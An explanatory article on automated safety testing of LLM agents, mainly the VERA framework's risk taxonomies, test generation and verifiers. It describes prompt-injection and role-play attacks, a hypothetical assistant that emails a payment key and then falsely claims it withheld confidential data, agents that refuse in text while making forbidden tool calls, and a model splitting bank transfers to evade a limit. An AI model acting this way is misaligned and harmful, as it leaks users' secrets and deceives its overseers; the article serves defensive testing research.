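# Automated safety testing of LLM agents: finding risks, generating tests and judging outcomes from recorded evidence

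## What a safety test of an agent has to establish

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. Some of the text the model writes consists of tool calls, which are structured instructions to do things such as read a file or send a message to a given address. The surrounding software, called the agent framework or harness, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is one such framework. A test of an agent therefore evaluates the model and the framework together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

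A safety test runs an agent under controlled conditions to find out whether it causes harm. A tester can usually judge a chatbot by reading the transcript, because the system produces only text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, explains why agents are different. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. Harm can also build up over many small steps, and agents read material written by strangers and may act on it at once. The tester therefore has to establish what happened to the files, mailboxes and accounts that the agent could reach. Automated safety testing uses software to look for risks, write and run tests, and judge the results, with little human authoring.

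### An assistant with a mailbox and a secret

Suppose a small company gives an assistant access to its email and to a code repository. A configuration file in the repository holds the secret key that the company's software uses to charge customers' cards. An outside contractor writes to ask why last night's build failed, and an employee tells the assistant to answer her. The assistant finds her message, opens several files, including the configuration file, and sends a reply with that whole file pasted at the bottom. It then falsely tells the employee, "Done. I explained the error and left out anything confidential."

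One kind of evidence about this run is its trajectory, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results from the employee's instruction to the closing line. Researchers disagree about whether the trajectory should also include the model's reasoning. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) include it in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), who introduce the VERA testing framework in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, leave it out because most deployed agent frameworks do not expose it and because they hold that actions and their effects determine whether a run was safe.

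The environment state is what the files, mailboxes and other services contain at a given moment. In this case, the relevant part is the contractor's inbox after the run. The tool record is a log of every tool call, its arguments and its result. A service outside the agent keeps this log, so the model cannot alter it afterwards. The self-report is the agent's own statement of what it did, refused or completed, and in this case it is false. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may claim to have refused after making a harmful call, or claim to have complied without changing anything.

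A safety test needs both the environment state and the tool record. If the assistant only opens the configuration file, no file or mailbox changes, so the tool record holds the only trace. If the assistant sends the key and then deletes the sent message, the company's own mailbox keeps no trace of it, but the tool record does. However, the tool record may also contain a call to send the key even though the mail server rejected the message and nothing left the company.

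### Request, willingness, attempt, harm

Feng and colleagues complain that most existing evaluations conflate an unsafe request, a textual statement of intent or an attempted action with a realized violation. Applied to the assistant, the distinctions look like this:

| | In the example | Where the tester finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request | A message asks the assistant to send the configuration file to an outsider | The test's own input |
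| Statement of willingness | The assistant replies that it will send the file | The agent's messages |
| Attempted action | The assistant calls the send-mail tool with the key in the text | The tool record |
| Realized harm | The key sits in an outsider's mailbox | The environment state |

The request doesn't have to come from the user. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt injection as inserting instructions into the text a model reads to hijack its behaviour, either directly through the user's input or indirectly through material a tool retrieves. A line hidden in the contractor's email ("also attach the configuration file") would be an indirect injection. The line's presence in the mailbox doesn't show how the agent behaves, because the agent may well ignore it.

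A model that refuses a harmful request in text may still carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Some of that gap may come from wording, since the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not. However, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) also found the mismatch within single runs. In all six models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, there were runs where the final text refused the request although the agent had made the forbidden call. In 219 of these runs, the agent had been expressly instructed to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool.

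An agent can attempt a harmful action without causing harm. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get round it. In one case, the model was asked to move $2,000. Without tools, it refused. With tools, in a bank that recorded violations but let them through, it made two transfers of $1,000. In a bank that blocked violations, it tried to send the full $2,000 and failed. In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time in the blocking bank and completed one 41% of the time in the permissive bank. The reported violation rate can therefore double depending on whether the tester counts attempts or completed transfers, but the two figures come from separate sets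 of runs and do not show that half of all attempts failed.

Whether a tester should count attempts or effects depends on the question, since attempts are better evidence about the model and effects are better evidence about the whole deployed system, including its guards. Cartagena and Teixeira deliberately score attempts. They found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. A company that looked only at leaks would have wrongly credited the models for a reduction that came from the guard.

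A clean result is also ambiguous because, if no key leaves the company, the assistant may have recognized the danger or may have failed to find the file. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, sorts every safety-critical moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. The share of harmless moments is therefore the share of safe actions plus the share in which the agent did nothing useful. Among the models Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

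### The oracle problem

All this assumes that someone can tell a harmful outcome from a harmless one. Software engineers have worried about the general problem of judging a system's behaviour since the 1970s. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes between correct and incorrect behaviour of the system under test. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is one line of code that checks whether the output equals the input times itself. Few systems have such an exact specification. Engineers have made much more progress in generating test inputs automatically than in judging the results, and where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge them.

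Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle, D, with the ground truth, G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. Each returns "true" for a test run *a* to mark the behaviour as acceptable. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything acceptable. In general, no oracle is both. In a safety test, an unsound oracle misses leaks and an incomplete one raises false alarms.

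Both errors are easy to make with agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined a defence that takes dangerous tools, such as the one for sending email, away from an office assistant. By the benchmark's own check, the defence cut the attack success rate (the share of adversarial runs counted as unsafe) from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent had invited the attacker's outside address to a calendar event and put the payload in the invitation, which the check missed because it looked only for an email. One run isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a check limited to one channel can miss a leak through another.

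Anthropic gives an example of the opposite error. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. (A pass-or-fail check can't settle whether an agent should exploit loopholes.) Authorization can cause a similar problem. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the key to the company's new payment provider, the key would again be in an outside mailbox, but nothing would be wrong. The rule for deciding the outcome therefore has to specify who may receive what.

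Testers also cannot rely on what Barr and colleagues call implicit oracles, which catch obvious faults such as a crash, because an agent can leak a credential without crashing.

Agents are also difficult to test because the same test may pass today and fail tomorrow, even if nobody has changed the agent. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different runs may be acceptable. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that outputs vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model deterministic.

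One remedy is to judge only the final state and let the agent reach it by any route. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark that takes roughly this approach. Its oracle executes a reference sequence of tool calls, compares the resulting database with the one the agent left behind, and also requires certain strings in what the agent wrote. The drawback is that the oracle is now a program with several components, which can also have bugs.

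The other remedy is to run the same test many times. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish atomic oracles, which judge one run, from aggregated oracles, which combine the verdicts on many runs. The rule for combining verdicts depends on how serious a violation would be. A politeness test may pass if most answers are polite, but a test of a strict requirement, which surely includes keeping a payment key secret, should fail on a single violation.

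Suppose the assistant leaks the key in one run out of ten, and that runs are independent. A single test will miss the leak 90% of the time, but an attacker who can try ten times will get the key at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic's guide distinguishes pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, from pass@k, the probability that at least one does. A defender needs every run to be safe, so pass^k is the relevant measure for defence, while pass@k measures an attacker's chance of getting the key at least once. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary requests with risky consequences, applies the defender's standard by running each task five times and counting it as reliably safe only if all five runs are free of violations. An agent that leaks one time in ten would still pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

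### From counting refusals to checking state

Early safety tests of language models mostly avoided these problems because they sent harmful prompts and counted refusals. Many used red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures first. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, tested actions instead of words without building real tools. One instance of GPT-4 simulated the tools by making up a plausible result for each call, and a second judged whether the run was safe. This approach was flexible and needed few resources, but the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. Cartagena and Teixeira report a Cohen's kappa of 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

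*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the judging step alone by giving 11 models 569 records of agent runs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 74%, against 51% for random guessing, and no other model clearly beat chance. Judges could do better with more help. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave its judge a checklist of safe and risky outcomes for each scenario and reported 90% accuracy on 100 runs that experts had also assessed.

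In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the emulator with working simulations of an office suite, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, each with a state that persists from one tool call to the next. They replaced the judge with a function for each user task and each attacker's goal that inspects this state and returns yes or no. They did this because a prompt injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model that simulates the tools or grades the run, whereas ordinary code does not follow instructions hidden in an email. However, each function checks only what its programmer thought of, and the calendar leak that Owiredu-Ashley found took place in AgentDojo's own office suite.

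Such tests also take a lot of work to build. People designed AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand, and Feng and colleagues argue that in benchmarks of this kind, each new risk, tool or agent framework requires coordinated changes in several layers of the software. A framework that automates this work has to do three things. First, it has to find risks worth testing, and keep finding them as agents gain new abilities. Second, it has to turn a phrase like "credential leak" into a test case with a target violation, a starting state (for example, a mailbox and a repository with a key in it) and a rule for deciding the outcome. Third, it has to apply that rule to the evidence from each run. VERA, released in July 2026, attempts all three in a single pipeline that starts with research papers and ends with verdicts based on environment state and tool records.

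## Building a list of risks from research papers

Feng and colleagues use a language model called the Summary Agent to find risks worth testing. It reads papers on agent safety and sorts what it finds into taxonomies, which are lists that branch from broad groups into specific entries.

### Three trees

VERA keeps three taxonomies, each arranged as a tree. The risk tree lists harmful consequences, such as disclosing a credential or changing files without permission. The method tree lists ways to induce them, such as prompt injection, role play or splitting a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. The environment tree lists the services an agent acts through, such as email, code hosting and payments. VERA builds tests from the entries at the bottom of each tree, called leaves.

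In the earlier example, where an assistant emailed a payment key to a contractor, the harm is credential disclosure, the environment is email, and the method might be a line hidden in the contractor's message. A single list would need separate entries for this combination, for the same leak through a chat service, and for a leak that the attacker obtains through role play. With separate trees, 124 + 77 + 30 = 231 leaves describe 124 × 77 × 30 = 286,440 combinations, although many make no sense and have to be thrown out later. Adding a new kind of service requires one new leaf in the environment tree, compared with up to 9,548 new entries in a single list.

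Other researchers also use three dimensions but choose different ones. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a guard model for agents, uses the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting real-world harm. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework and has the same first author as VERA, records each threat as a risk category, an attack pattern and a failure mode. The failure mode explains why the agent did not stop, for example because it trusted outside content too much or overlooked how one step would affect a later one. VERA has no tree for failure modes, which is consistent with judging runs only by what an outsider can observe. As a result, a VERA test can show that the key leaked without showing why the agent let it happen.

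Harms are also hard to separate from methods. VERA treats privilege escalation (gaining more access than one was granted) as a risk, while BraveGuard treats it as an attack pattern. It's arguably both, since someone who gains administrator rights has already broken a rule and can use those rights to break others. BraveGuard's risk categories include "tool feedback manipulation", which sounds more like a method than a harm.

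### How a concept becomes a leaf

The Summary Agent starts with broad search terms taken from public work on agent safety. Feng and colleagues say that these terms are general concepts and contain no labels, examples or task descriptions from the tests used later. In each round, the agent retrieves a batch of documents and revises both the trees and the search terms:

(Tₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁) = Φ(Tₜ, Qₜ, Pₜ)

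Here Tₜ stands for the three trees at round *t*, Qₜ for the current queries, Pₜ for the documents retrieved and Φ for the update procedure. The agent extracts candidate concepts from each document and applies one of four operations to each tree:

- Create: if no leaf covers the concept and at least five distinct papers or attack scenarios support it, add a leaf.
- Update: if a leaf already covers the concept, add the new evidence to that leaf.
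- Merge: if two leaves describe the same thing in different words, combine them.
- Delete: if a merge or reclassification leaves a leaf with no evidence, remove it.

The agent then looks for thinly populated branches, concepts it could not resolve and unfamiliar terms, and writes the next round's queries from them.

Suppose, for example, that the first round retrieves two papers in which a poisoned document makes an office assistant set up a calendar job that forwards the user's mail to a stranger every night. The method, indirect prompt injection, and the environment, a calendar service, already have leaves, so the agent adds both papers to those leaves as evidence. The harm, an unauthorized action scheduled for later, has no leaf. Two papers are too few to create one, but the unresolved concept leads to new queries about agents and scheduled tasks.

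The second round finds four more papers, and the agent creates a leaf called "unauthorized scheduled action". In the third round, it notices that an existing leaf, "persistence through timed jobs", describes the same harm in the vocabulary of coding agents, and it merges the two. An older leaf, "calendar tampering", rested on five papers that also turn out to be about scheduled actions. The agent moves those papers to the merged leaf and deletes the empty one. (The illustration assumes that the agent remembers the first two papers while the concept is below the threshold. Feng and colleagues don't explain how it keeps count.)

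The loop stops when the retrieval budget runs out. VERA's run processed about 800 papers from arXiv and OpenReview and produced 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments. Feng and colleagues say that merging and deleting let the trees settle into a stable structure. However, the budget can run out before the trees stop changing, and they give no round-by-round counts, so it is unclear whether the risk tree had levelled off at 124 risks or would have kept growing with a larger budget. BraveGuard's search can end when it no longer yields new keywords, which is a more informative stopping rule.

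VERA leaves out attacks that act only during training, such as poisoning fine-tuning data or planting a backdoor in the model. A tester who can only send messages to a finished agent and alter its tool results cannot carry out such attacks. VERA keeps some categories that sound related to training if an attacker can exploit them through ordinary queries. One example is membership inference, which means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of deployed agents, but it means a good VERA result is little evidence that nobody tampered with the model before deployment.

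### Lists from other sources

BraveGuard is the method most similar to VERA's first stage. It trains guard models to label an agent's trajectory safe or unsafe. It starts from terms such as "memory poisoning" and "data exfiltration", searches for documents published before a cutoff date, and adds or drops keywords based on what it finds. With 97 queries and 110 papers published up to January 1, 2026, it produced 28 risk categories and 32 attack methods. When the guard model mislabels a run from a held-out validation set, BraveGuard uses the error to guide its next round of searching and may change the taxonomy. Feng and colleagues say that VERA's verified runs also feed back into risk exploration, but their update formula has no term for test results.

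*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes only its attack methods from research papers. The system, which tests chat models rather than agents, searches for papers from the past year and scores each one for novelty, difference from known attacks and reported success. It then writes code for the promising attacks, tries them on part of an existing benchmark and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. It can therefore adopt an attack found in only one paper, as long as the attack works.

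This is a better filter than counting papers, but it suits only one of VERA's three trees. An experiment can show that a method works, but not that a consequence is harmful enough to list. AutoRedTeamer takes its harms from AIR, an existing taxonomy with 314 categories.

Experts can also write the list themselves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides agent failures into five dimensions and 16 subcategories. The dimensions cover agents misunderstanding the user, pursuing the wrong goal, becoming unreliable under pressure or over long tasks, resisting or evading supervision, and exceeding their authority. For each subcategory, experts write seven complete scenarios, which a language model uses as examples when it generates more.

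The SAGE scheme includes failures that a list of attacks can easily miss, such as an agent carrying on after its supervisor tells it to stop, which is a failure even if nobody attacked the agent. None of VERA's eight top-level risk groups, which include privacy, malware generation and harmful output, is named for failures of supervision, though some leaf categories may cover them. SAGE is laborious to extend, because each new subcategory needs a definition and seven more scenarios from experts.

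*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with fixed risk categories from an earlier benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, and fills in the details from the agent's own tools. For example, given the category "leak private information" and an agent that can send email, a language model proposes specific outcomes such as leaking a password or a social security number. In the paper's experiments, this method produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of risky outcome as the baseline methods. A tester who gives the agent a new tool can generate tests for it the same day, without waiting for a new paper. However, the method doesn't cover dangers outside the fixed categories, even if the agent gets more tools.

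Some taxonomies start from laws and ethical principles. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs* draws four categories of harm from international governance instruments and moral philosophy, and its interdisciplinary team adjusted them after surveying 250 members of the public. *DriveSafe* (2026) uses regulations to build a list of 129 risks for driving assistants, each with one handwritten prompt. This approach can include serious harms that no researcher has demonstrated, and it gives a reason for calling something a harm. But both examples cover only a model's responses, so testing an agent still requires translating a principle such as privacy into particular recipients, files and tool calls. *DriveSafe* also acknowledges that new risks may appear that its list does not capture.

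OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools, adapts that list and earlier agent benchmarks into 6 categories and 16 subcategories, shifting the emphasis from harmful content to unauthorized actions. The top ten gives testers terms that security teams already know, but its headings are too broad to serve as test cases.

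| Framework | Source of risk categories | Number | How a new risk enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | About 800 papers | 124 | Five papers or attack scenarios support it |
| BraveGuard | 110 papers | 28 | A search finds it, or a guard model's errors point to it |
| SAGE | Experts | 16 | Experts define it and write seven scenarios |
| SIRAJ | An earlier benchmark | 4 tested per agent | A person adds a category; a model adds details from the tools |
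| DriveSafe | Regulation | 129 | A person adds it and writes a prompt |
| *When the Manual Lies* | OWASP and agent benchmarks | 16 | A person revises the scheme |

The numbers in the table can't be used to compare coverage, because a list of 124 narrow risks may miss an area that one of SAGE's 16 broad subcategories includes.

### Are papers a good guide?

BraveGuard provides the most direct evidence that drawing risks from papers helps. It trained the same guard model on tasks generated from different taxonomies and tested it on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents that use computers. The model reached an F1 score of 62% with a fixed, human-specified taxonomy. Adding risks and attacks found in papers raised this to 79%, and using the model's errors to guide further rounds raised it to 89%.

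That is a large gain, but it comes from one guard model and one agent configuration. AgentHazard also shares several authors with BraveGuard, including the first author. The team kept the benchmark's test cases and labels out of training, but the benchmark and the list of risks may still reflect the same people's view of what is dangerous. The better classifier shows that the papers supplied useful training examples, but not that the list of risks is close to complete.

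Papers on a new risk arrive late, and VERA's five-paper threshold adds to the delay. If one paper a month describes the risk, reaching the threshold takes about five months, and at one paper a quarter it takes more than a year. Limited retrieval makes this worse for obscure topics, so the procedure favours topics that are already popular. If the search finds each relevant paper with probability one half, independently of the others, a risk with eight papers has only a 36% chance of reaching five, while a risk with forty papers is almost certain to.

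Without a threshold, the Summary Agent might add a leaf for every new phrase that a researcher coins. But the threshold is a weak test of whether several groups have independently found the same risk. Five papers satisfy it even if they all come from the same laboratory. The rule also accepts attack scenarios in place of papers, and a single paper may contain five.

The literature that VERA draws on also covers some risks more than others. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 13 mainly test attacks that arrive through the environment, and only 6 test the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. A system that learns about risks from this literature will probably have the same emphasis.

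Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, compared research with practice for AI coding tools. They selected 185 papers from 22 leading venues and, from the public issue trackers of such tools, confirmed 547 safety failures that users had reported. They then counted how often each type of failure appeared in the two collections:

| Type of failure | User reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
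| Violating an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying data, code or files | 134 | 0 |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages | 1 | 6 |
| Violating copyright | 1 | 10 |

Of the 28 types in the full table, only four appear in five or more papers: leaking secrets, violating copyright, inventing packages and producing offensive or biased code. A rule that kept only types found in at least five papers would have left out the three failures that users reported most often.

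The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The paper counts add up to only 59, although the collection contains 185 papers. The table also lists no papers on insecure coding practices. Its example of that risk is a SQL injection flaw, which earlier work has examined extensively according to the same article, so a zero can't be taken to mean that no one has studied the risk. User reports are biased too, because people are more likely to report a deleted database than a subtle copyright problem, and the reports don't show how often a failure occurs per task. VERA's search also differs because it covers preprints on many kinds of agents. Even so, a gap of 221 to 2 is hard to explain by counting errors alone, and I would not use the number of papers on a risk to estimate how common it is.

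VERA also has a gap that reading more papers would not fix. It builds each test goal from one leaf of each tree, so every goal includes an attack method, but many failures involve no attacker. Li and colleagues describe how an agent that runs out of room in its context window may summarize the conversation and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent may then do something destructive during ordinary work. VERA could list the damage in its risk tree, but its method tree has no natural place for the dropped instruction that caused it.

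### Vulnerability databases and human checks

Feng and colleagues suggest that the same loop could "in principle" read vulnerability databases, vendors' security advisories and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real intruders use. They did not try this. BraveGuard searches security reports as well as papers, but its reported results cover only papers.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer, though by hand. It tests whether agents will carry out dangerous operations on a real operating system. Of its 117 basic test cases, 44 come from two vulnerability databases (CVE and GitHub's advisory database), 18 from reports by professional penetration testers, and 55 from a language model whose output people refined. People rewrote every case as an instruction to an agent and tried it on a live system. The team also labelled the cases with 14 types of hazard aligned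 with MITRE ATT&CK. These cases show that vulnerability records can supply agent tests, but neither LITMUS nor any other framework compared here used such records to update a taxonomy automatically.

Such feeds would probably shorten the delay for flaws in tools and plugins. They would help less with the failures that coding users report most, because vulnerability databases record defects in software products. An agent that ignores the instruction "do not modify any existing code" may wreck a project even though no product has a defect to register. Incident reports are a more promising source for those failures, and categories derived from real coding sessions already exist.

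A list of risks needs checking whatever its source, but Feng and colleagues report no human check of VERA's trees. Al Hasan and Biswas had two trained annotators label sets of 30 and 39 incidents and compared their labels with the first author's, obtaining Cohen's kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. VERA has no comparable figure for whether its leaves are distinct, whether the papers behind a leaf describe that risk, or whether the Summary Agent merged items it should have kept separate. Some of the top-level method groups seem to overlap. For example, "jailbreak" and "roleplay and persona" are separate groups, although role play is a common way to jailbreak a model.

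Feng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the three dimensions combine sensibly. They argue that large blocks of combinations would otherwise fail when run, yet the execution success rate was above 40% for every pairing of a risk group with an environment group and of an environment group with a method group. But VERA removes incompatible combinations before it runs anything, which partly explains why no large block failed. High success rates also can't show whether a risk is missing from the trees.

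A better check would be to stop the literature search at a past date and count how many incidents reported in the following year fit an existing leaf. BraveGuard's search already has a cutoff date, and public issue trackers could supply the incidents.

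## Combining risks, methods and environments into runnable tests

Testing an agent for a leaf such as "credential disclosure" requires deciding which credential is at stake, where it is stored, who must not receive it and what would prove that they received it. In VERA's second stage, a language model makes these decisions and stores them as a test case that software can run.

### The test case as a triple

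Feng and colleagues define a test case as three things:

σ = ⟨g, s₀, V_g⟩

The goal *g* is the violation that the test tries to cause. VERA calls this a "safety goal", which is easy to misread because it describes a harm. The starting state *s₀* is what the mailboxes, repositories and other services contain before the agent acts. The verifier *V_g* is a program that checks whether *g* happened.

When an agent A runs the case in an environment E, the run leaves a trajectory τ and a final state s_T, and the verifier computes a verdict *y* from them:

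(τ, s_T) = Exec(A, E, σ)

y = V_g(τ, s_T) ∈ {0, 1}

A 1 means the violation took place. Malicious text in a message, a tool result or the starting state is never enough for a 1.

The goal, setup and verifier have to match. If the goal concerns a payment key but the setup plants a database password, the verifier will search for a key that doesn't exist and return 0 whatever the agent does. The tester would then wrongly take the 0 as evidence that the agent is safe.

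### From three labels to a planted key

In Feng and colleagues' own example, the three leaves are data leakage, prompt injection and code hosting. A language model called the goal composer, *G*, turns them into a goal:

g = G(r, m, e; D)

Here *r*, *m* and *e* are the risk, method and environment, and *D* is a changing set of example goals and environment descriptions. For these labels, the composer produces the goal "exposing protected repository credentials through a code-hosting workflow". Every accepted goal must name a violation, the resource or service where it occurs, and enough conditions to decide whether it occurred. An automatic check rejects malformed goals and goals with very short descriptions.

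A model then builds the starting state by calling the services' own programming interfaces. Feng and colleagues mention an email that contains a password, a repository with a vulnerable dependency and a pending payment as typical preparations. For the credential goal, suppose the model creates a private repository, commits a configuration file with a made-up payment key *k*, and opens a public issue asking why last night's build failed. The agent's legitimate task is to answer the issue. A simple verifier would be:

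V_g = 1 if k appears in any text on the code-hosting server that outsiders can read, and 0 otherwise

If *k* is a long random string, a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the check would miss a key that the agent emailed to someone or published in encoded form. Encoding is one of the attack families in VERA's method tree, so a verifier for this goal should handle it, though whether it does depends on the model that wrote the verifier.

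The model writes the setup only once. VERA records the service calls as a script, replays it verbatim before every run, and reuses the same verifier. Two agents therefore face the same repository, key and check, which would not be the case if the model wrote a new setup each time.

Replaying the script also repeats any mistakes in it. If the model had committed the key to a public repository, every agent would start with the key already leaked, and the verifier above would return 1 for an agent that did nothing. A tester could catch this by running the verifier on the starting state before the agent acts, but Feng and colleagues describe no such check.

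### Filters and variants

VERA discards a combination if the environment lacks the resources or actions that the goal needs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this filter still lets through, for example, some tests of privilege escalation in travel services, although such services have no system-level privileges to gain.

VERA also removes goals that differ only in wording. It compares goals by the meaning of the risk, the target resource, the intended change of state and the execution context. This list doesn't include the attack method, unless "execution context" covers it. The goal in the example doesn't mention prompt injection, so a role-play attack on the same credentials could yield the same goal, and VERA might drop one of the two as a duplicate.

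After compiling the remaining goals into full test cases, VERA removes further duplicates and any case whose outcome depends on the model's private reasoning. It then makes three variants of each scenario:

- In the benign variant, nobody attacks. The agent simply has to answer the question about the build.
- In the single-channel variant, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the agent into exposing the key. The tools return true results.
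- In the multi-channel variant, the user is still the attacker, and the tool gateway also inserts hostile instructions into selected tool results, such as the text of the issue.

Comparing the two attacked variants shows how much poisoned tool results add to the effect of a hostile user. It can't show the effect of poisoned results alone, because VERA has no variant in which an honest user sets a routine task and the only attack comes through the tools. The employee whose assistant read a contractor's email with a hidden instruction faced this kind of attack.

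*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing persistent assistants such as OpenClaw, places malicious instructions only in the environment or in files that an earlier attack has already poisoned. Li, Hu and colleagues object to letting the attacker control the user's messages because, they argue, a user's own request to edit a configuration file is hard to regard as harmful.

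In VERA's benign variant, the verifier checks whether the agent finished the legitimate task. The published benign figures therefore don't show how often the violation occurs without an attack, or how often the violation check raises a false alarm in those runs.

### From 286,440 combinations to 1,600 scenarios

The 124 risks and 77 methods form 9,548 pairs, and VERA samples ten environments for each pair instead of trying all 30.

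| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of leaves | 286,440 | |
| Ten environments per risk–method pair | 95,480 | 33.3% |
| Goals left after the compatibility and duplicate checks | 39,078 | 40.9% |
| Scenarios in the released benchmark, VERA-Bench | 1,600 | 4.1% |

With three variants of each scenario, VERA-Bench contains 4,800 tests.

The last step removes about 24 of every 25 goals. Feng and colleagues attribute this to compilation and quality filtering but don't say how many goals failed for each reason. The final total of 1,600 is round enough that it looks more like a chosen size than a count of the goals that survived. If the team stopped at 1,600, the benchmark could easily grow, but if most goals failed to compile, VERA's generator is much less reliable than you would think from the finished benchmark.

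The environments may also be less varied than the number of leaves suggests. Feng and colleagues list five backend services: email, code hosting, payments, instant messaging and web search. The environment tree also covers travel and customer-relationship software, but they don't explain what stands in for an airline or a customer database.

### Covering arrays

Software engineers have long had too many combinations to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo looked for a way around this by studying how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws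 behind 109 medical device recalls. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

This finding greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could include every combination of values for any four inputs. This is possible because each test covers 4,845 sets of four inputs at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

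The tool for this is a covering array. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, write it as CA(N; t, k, v), a table with N rows and k columns whose entries each take one of v values. Each row is a test and each column is a factor. The requirement is that any t columns contain every possible combination of t values in at least one row. When t = 2, engineers call this pairwise testing. With two risks, two methods and two environments there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

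| Risk | Method | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Prompt injection | Email |
| Data leakage | Role play | Code hosting |
| Deleting files | Prompt injection | Code hosting |
| Deleting files | Role play | Email |

*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) explains that if all the tests pass, any remaining fault must involve more than t factors, which here means all three. The table leaves out data leakage through prompt injection in code hosting, so an agent that failed only on that combination would pass all four tests.

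### How much VERA covers

VERA's three factors have different numbers of values, so it would need what *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) calls a mixed covering array. Each test contains exactly one pair of a risk and a method, so covering all 9,548 such pairs takes at least 9,548 tests. That number would also be enough if every combination were valid. One could number the values of each factor and use environment (i + j) mod 30 for the test that combines risk *i* with method *j*. Each risk would then be paired with all 30 environments as *j* runs through the methods, and each method would be paired with all 30 as *i* runs through the risks.

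VERA-Bench has 1,600 scenarios, so it can cover at most 1,600 of the 9,548 risk–method pairs (16.8%). It reaches that maximum only if every scenario uses a different pair. If scenarios were assigned to pairs at random, the expected coverage would be 15.4%. Feng and colleagues report that their runs are unevenly distributed, which would probably lower coverage further. The maximum is 43% for risk–environment pairs and 69% for method–environment pairs.

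Some of the missing pairs may not make sense. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) describes covering arrays that account for constraints on which values can be combined. If only half of the risk–method pairs were valid, VERA's maximum coverage would rise to 33.5%, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many are. They had 39,078 goals to choose from, about four for every risk–method pair. They could have covered far more pairs by compiling one goal from each before taking a second from any, although covering them all would have required a larger benchmark.

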